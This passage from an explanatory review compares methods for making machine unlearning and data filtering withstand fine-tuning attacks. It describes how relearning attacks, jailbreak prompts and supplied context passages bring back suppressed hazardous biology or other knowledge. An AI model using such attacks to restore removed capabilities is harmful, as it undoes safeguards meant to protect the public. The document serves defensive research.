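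‖θ_U − θ_P‖ = √( Σᵢ (θ_U,ᵢ − θ_P,ᵢ)² )

The methods that were easiest to reverse changed the weights least. Methods that also shrink the weights during training changed them more, and their networks recovered less of the suppressed behavior.

A plausible reason is that the original network already performed well on the retain set. If unlearning leaves the weights close to their original values, further training on the retain set can move them back, and the network then classifies the forgotten pictures correctly again.

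The researchers also measured accuracy along the straight line between the two networks, (1 − t)θ_P + tθ_U, as t goes from 0 to 1. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original and the retrained reference but not between the original and the SCRUB network, which suggests that SCRUB had stayed in the same region as the original. Plain distance predicted resistance more reliably than this measure did.

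Two of their own methods increase this distance. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the network by training on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg minimizes

L_retain(θ) − c‖θ − θ_P‖

where c sets how strongly to reward moving away. Both resisted recovery much better than earlier methods, in tests whose fine-tuning data included 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures. A third method, which tries to create a drop in accuracy between the two networks without directly increasing the distance, did less well. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

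Distance can't be the whole explanation, because in many networks one can double the weights that enter a neuron and halve those that leave it without changing any output. The weights can therefore change a lot without the network forgetting anything. Siddiqui and colleagues tested only image classifiers. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a related method, which repeatedly averages a network's weights with random weights like those it had before training.

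Another approach is to train the model against simulated attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduces TAR, which simulates attackers fine-tuning the model and trains it so that their attacks fail. The paper reports safeguards that survive thousands of fine-tuning steps. But when Siddiqui and colleagues applied TAR to their unlearned image networks, it added no resistance. That test alone isn't decisive, because TAR was designed for language models. However, O'Brien and colleagues cite two evaluations in which TAR also had difficulty withstanding fine-tuning in language models and made the models' text less fluent.

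### Sharpness-aware unlearning

A developer can look for weights where small changes don't bring the old output back, rather than moving the weights as far as possible. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* after seeing how easily NPO fails. When they used NPO to suppress hazardous biology in the chat model Zephyr, a single pass of fine-tuning on 20 to 60 examples from the forget set made it give harmful answers again.

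Let L_forget be a loss that is low when the content is suppressed, such as NPO's. Sharpness-aware unlearning minimizes its worst value within a distance ρ of the current weights:

minimize over θ: [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) ] + λ L_retain(θ)

Here δ is a small change to the weights, standing in for an attacker's fine-tuning, and λ sets the importance of the retain set. For small ρ, the worst change points along the gradient, so the first term is approximately

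L_forget(θ) + ρ‖∇L_forget(θ)‖

Suppose two models both have a forget loss of 0.10, but the gradient has length 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. With ρ = 0.1, the first model scores 0.15 and the second 0.60. Training therefore favors the first, where the loss is nearly flat.

Fan and colleagues report that sharpness-aware training consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and the Harry Potter books. It also helped against jailbreaks. But in an outside test, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models for 40 and then 500 steps. The protection weakened considerably in the longer attack.

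SAUL, the 2026 method by Choi and colleagues, is mainly an attempt to make this kind of training less damaging. It applies the sharpness step to both the forget set and the retain set. If L is now the ordinary loss on the forget set, which unlearning should raise, and α is the threshold above which SAUL eases off, the pressure to forget, λ, changes at each step to

λ_new = max(0, λ + μ(α − L))

where μ controls the speed of adjustment. The pressure can fall all the way to zero. SAUL calculates L at the nearby point where recovery would be easiest, so the threshold applies to a small neighborhood of weights.

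On TOFU, the full method scored 72.8 out of 100 for usefulness on questions outside the forget set. It scored 66.0 without the sharpness step on the forget side, 57.3 without the threshold control (a rule for when to stop), and 61.2 without either. All four versions had forgotten nearly everything they were supposed to. The sharpness step made the model less useful on its own, and helped only when combined with the threshold control.

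The same pattern appeared with hazardous knowledge. When Choi and colleagues tuned several methods until Zephyr was close to guessing on WMDP, its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 58.1 to 54.2 percent with SAUL, but to 41.4 percent with Fan and colleagues' method. On the Harry Potter books, SAUL removed much more knowledge than retraining would have. The model's score for knowledge of the books fell from 59.4 to 0.8, compared with 28.9 for a retrained reference. Its score for knowledge it should have kept fell from 66.9 to 48.3, compared with 74.5 for the reference.

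These results measure forgetting and usefulness, not relearning. Choi and colleagues warn that withstanding small weight changes doesn't imply resistance to recovery attacks. The neighborhood they protect is tiny, with a radius ρ of 0.001 in the main TOFU experiment. One step of Adam, a common training algorithm, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ can move each of a billion parameters by about 10⁻⁵. The total distance moved is then 10⁻⁵ × √10⁹, or about 0.3, roughly 300 times ρ. The flat region may extend beyond ρ, but the training never checks whether it does.

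### Training on a different answer

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) dropped the negative update. Another language model rewrites each question in the forget set in several ways, by changing the wording, adding a setting or some noise, or approaching the fact from another angle, such as by asking about the parts of an email address. It then writes a relevant but vague answer to each version. Asked how fans can contact Priya Gupta, an invented person, the trained model should mention ordinary electronic channels without giving her address.

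The model then trains on these new answers in the usual way, along with unfinished sentences, general questions and the retain set. Training makes the old answer less likely by raising the probability of the new ones, without penalizing the old answer directly. This avoids the gibberish that gradient ascent can cause.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7b-chat on TOFU and on KnowUnDo, a benchmark of synthetic private information. The NPO results are for the version with an ordinary retain loss.

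| Method | TOFU facts forgotten | TOFU facts kept | KnowUnDo facts forgotten | KnowUnDo facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 100% | 54% | 99% | 45% |
| ReLearn | 81% | 98% | 88% | 74% |

ReLearn kept far more of the other knowledge but left about a fifth of the TOFU facts in place. Human raters scored the relevance of its answers to the private questions at 4.72 out of 5, against 1.22 for a variant of NPO. The training used only reworded questions, so testing on the original TOFU questions also measured whether forgetting carried over to new wording.

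Xu and colleagues tested robustness in two ways. Switching the weights to a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits lowered the forgetting score by 18.2 percent for NPO and 9.7 percent for gradient ascent, but raised it by 1.4 percent for ReLearn. A jailbreak prompt lowered the score by 9.1 percent for NPO and 5.0 percent for gradient ascent, but raised it by 6.9 percent for ReLearn. Neither test involved further training, so they don't show whether the old answers would return after fine-tuning.

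Earlier findings suggest opposite answers about whether ReLearn's suppression would survive fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues found that models taught to say "I don't know" recovered suppressed names faster than models trained with penalties, and ReLearn also teaches an alternative answer. But Huang and colleagues found that varied safe responses lasted longer than a single stock refusal, and ReLearn's answers are deliberately varied. Someone would need to fine-tune a ReLearn model to find out which effect is stronger.

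The method takes fairly little compute and time. Generating the KnowUnDo data used about 1.15 million input tokens and 310,000 output tokens with the other model, and the whole process, including training, took four hours.

### Copying the model into a fresh network

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues used distillation to study whether a model that behaves exactly like a retrained reference has really lost the unwanted ability.

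"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" compares a 100-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean with a reference model trained on the English alone. The researchers trained the bilingual model to match the reference's outputs in both languages until the difference was close to zero. When they then fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the reference learned it. A randomly initialized model trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The researchers found the same pattern when the ability to be removed was multiplication and division.

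So two models can give practically the same answers and still differ greatly in how quickly an ability comes back, a difference that testing outputs alone could not reveal. The experiment also supports the explanation of the airplane results, because the model that relearned quickly had started from the original weights.

In practice, a developer won't have the reference to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore first suppressed the ability with a standard method, then used the suppressed model as the teacher for a randomly initialized student. The student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, so it has little opportunity to learn an ability that those outputs no longer show. In attacks of up to 500 steps at several learning rates, the students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the reference.

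Distillation also passes the teacher's faults on to the student. In the arithmetic experiment, an RMU teacher kept only 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8 percent of the forbidden problems right. A teacher trained to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens got 80 percent on addition and subtraction and 1.3 percent on the forbidden problems, and its student resisted relearning better. For the same reason, distillation probably won't make suppression broader. If a teacher still gives a suppressed fact in Russian and the distillation data includes Russian text on the subject, the student could learn it. A developer would have to close such gaps before distilling, for instance by choosing the training languages with COVER.

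Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation from the undamaged copy:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a network. A larger α, between 0 and 1, does more damage, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of 0.20, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weight. More damage generally made the suppression last longer, but the repair took more computation. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as the reference and used 60 to 80 percent of the computation that retraining would. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

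UNDO resembles Weight Distortion, which also damages a network and then repairs it. Two teams found that this approach makes forgetting more durable, one in image classifiers and the other in small language models.

The results were weaker on hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, which Google had pretrained. UNDO improved resistance across seven kinds of attack, but MMLU scores were 4.88 percent lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between durability and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues blame insufficient repair, because their distillation data was only 0.015 percent the size of the original pretraining data. That may be right, but a fuller repair would also require much more compute.

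### Filtering the data before pretraining

Developers don't need to suppress knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, and the resulting models had little knowledge of it. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two key terms from a list that a language model had drawn from 24,453 biology documents. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, while the other used a small classifier to keep some of them in the last phase of training. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

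The 10,000-step attack that these models withstood used 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pretraining could resist. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. This didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but Circuit Breaker quickly stopped working.

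The researchers caution that the attack was small, taking only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Data may be a bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect.

Discarding whole documents also discards harmless text and can miss short harmful passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They note that GPT-2, an early model, learned some French from scattered phrases in English web pages, so models can evidently learn from small fragments. Because their own models were too small to show dangerous abilities, they used medicine as a stand-in. They marked medical tokens with a classifier, then either excluded those tokens from the training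 loss or replaced them with a placeholder.

The placeholder version of Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The document-filtered version matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models but still far from testing one. The filtered models scored close to guessing on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. They also report that token filtering was ten times more robust to deliberate fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

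### What filtering can't prevent

Filtered models can still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 biology questions, each paired with a passage containing the answer, like one a web search might return. Adding Circuit Breaker stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

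Besides filtering out real biology, the researchers tried teaching the model false biology. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the model's scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false documents made the model familiar enough with the subject to exploit cues in the tests.

Filtering is also less suited to propensities such as toxicity, possibly because a model needs some familiarity with harmful behavior to refuse it. For medicine, however, Rathi and Radford found that filtered models learned to refuse questions better than unfiltered ones did. Recognizing a medical question apparently takes much less knowledge than answering it.

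Filtering also has to happen before training, so if someone asked a company to remove their personal details from a finished model, the company would have to filter the data and train the model again.

### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the longest reported attacks and the main drawbacks. The tests differ too much for a strict ranking, since one used 500 steps on a small bilingual model and another used 10,000 steps on a much larger one.

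| Method | Longest fine-tuning test | Main cost | Who tested durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the weights away | 10 passes over mostly retained images | Lower accuracy on ordinary images | Siddiqui and colleagues, its authors |
| Sharpness-aware unlearning | 500 steps, with clear weakening | Loss of general knowledge | Fan and colleagues, its authors, and Lee and colleagues |
| ReLearn | None reported | Some facts remain | – |
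| Distillation after unlearning | 500 steps | Up to a full training run | Lee and colleagues, its authors |
| Document filtering | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Pretraining from scratch | O'Brien and colleagues, its authors |
| Token filtering | Ten times as robust as an unlearning method | Pretraining from scratch | Rathi and Radford, its authors |

Nearly all the favorable evidence comes from the people who designed the methods. Outside tests of sharpness-aware unlearning and TAR were less favorable, though two of the teams that ran them (Lee and colleagues, and Siddiqui and colleagues) were proposing their own alternatives. Filtering has the strongest support, because two teams working on different subjects both found that it lasts much longer than unlearning.

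Filtering may also be the broadest method, since deleting the source material removes a fact in every wording. But a filter can only remove what it detects, so an English list of terms would miss the same material in Korean. The breadth of methods that alter a finished model depends on the examples in the forget set. ReLearn varies these examples itself, while the other methods would need paraphrase augmentation or syntactic diversification.

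Distillation after unlearning looks like the best candidate for a model that already exists, at least for a developer who was going to distill it anyway and so would have little extra work. It still needs to be tested on a large model, with enough computation to repair the model properly. Like the other methods, it has been tested on suppressing knowledge, skills or particular training examples, so the results don't show whether a broad behavior such as writing insults would stay suppressed.
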